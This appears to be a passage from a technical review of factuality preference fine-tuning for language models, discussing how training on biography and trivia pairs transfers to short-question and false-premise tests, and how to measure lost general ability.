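Training on biographies improved the biographies the models wrote. LLaMA-3's also contained slightly more correct claims, so it didn't simply say less, but its accuracy on false premises fell by 27 points. Yuan and colleagues report a maximum drop of 8.47 points, but this matches the largest drop in the average over all four tests, and some drops on single tests were much larger. They also tried four other preference losses, and accuracy on short questions fell in all ten combinations of model and loss.

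Adding trivia pairs raised accuracy on short questions above the untrained model's in all ten cases, usually by more than atomic pairs did. This suggests that training should include the forms of question the model will need to answer in use. Some of the gain may come from the subject matter, since both the trivia and the short test questions are about well-known people.

Atomic pairs did better than trivia pairs on false premises in nine of ten cases, and LLaMA-3 reached 96.8% with one loss function. However, every question in that test has a false premise, so a model that always objected would score 100%. The same model answered 77.4% of the short questions correctly, so it didn't object to everything. A better test would pair each false-premise question with a nearly identical one whose premise is true. HalluScore, one of the benchmarks in *Jais 3*, comes closer to this by mixing 266 false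 or unanswerable premises into 621 questions.

Yuan and colleagues argue that transfer was poor because training changed the model's behaviour too little outside biographies. They found that training changed about a third as many word choices on open-ended topics as on biographies, but they made this comparison with LLaMA-2 and didn't include false-premise questions. A 27-point fall is hard to explain by too little change, so some harmful behaviour probably transferred as well.

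Accuracy on short questions fell sharply as the number of biography pairs grew. Pairs with a moderate gap in precision (0.1 to 0.2) transferred better than pairs with a larger gap.

Later methods also work with single facts. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) ranks answers by how well their individual facts agree with the model's other samples. Like FactTune's confidence scoring, this misses errors that the model repeats across samples, so a transfer test should include questions that the model reliably got wrong before fine-tuning. Mask-DPO improved answers on new topics but produced fewer correct claims in biographies, so new topics and new forms of question need separate tests.

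### Lost general ability

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their training harmed mathematics, programming or safety. This is a real risk, since OPA-DPO lowered scores on general tests. A reasonable minimum is one test each of mathematics, code, instruction following and refusal of unsafe requests, along with a count of answers that are repetitive or reach the length limit.

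Most general benchmarks score a refusal as an error, which can make a more cautious model look less able. If a model refuses 10% of the questions on a science exam and would have got half of those right, its score falls by five points even though its knowledge is unchanged. Running the exam again with an instruction to guess shows how much of the loss comes from refusals. Any remaining loss is more likely to be damage from the training.
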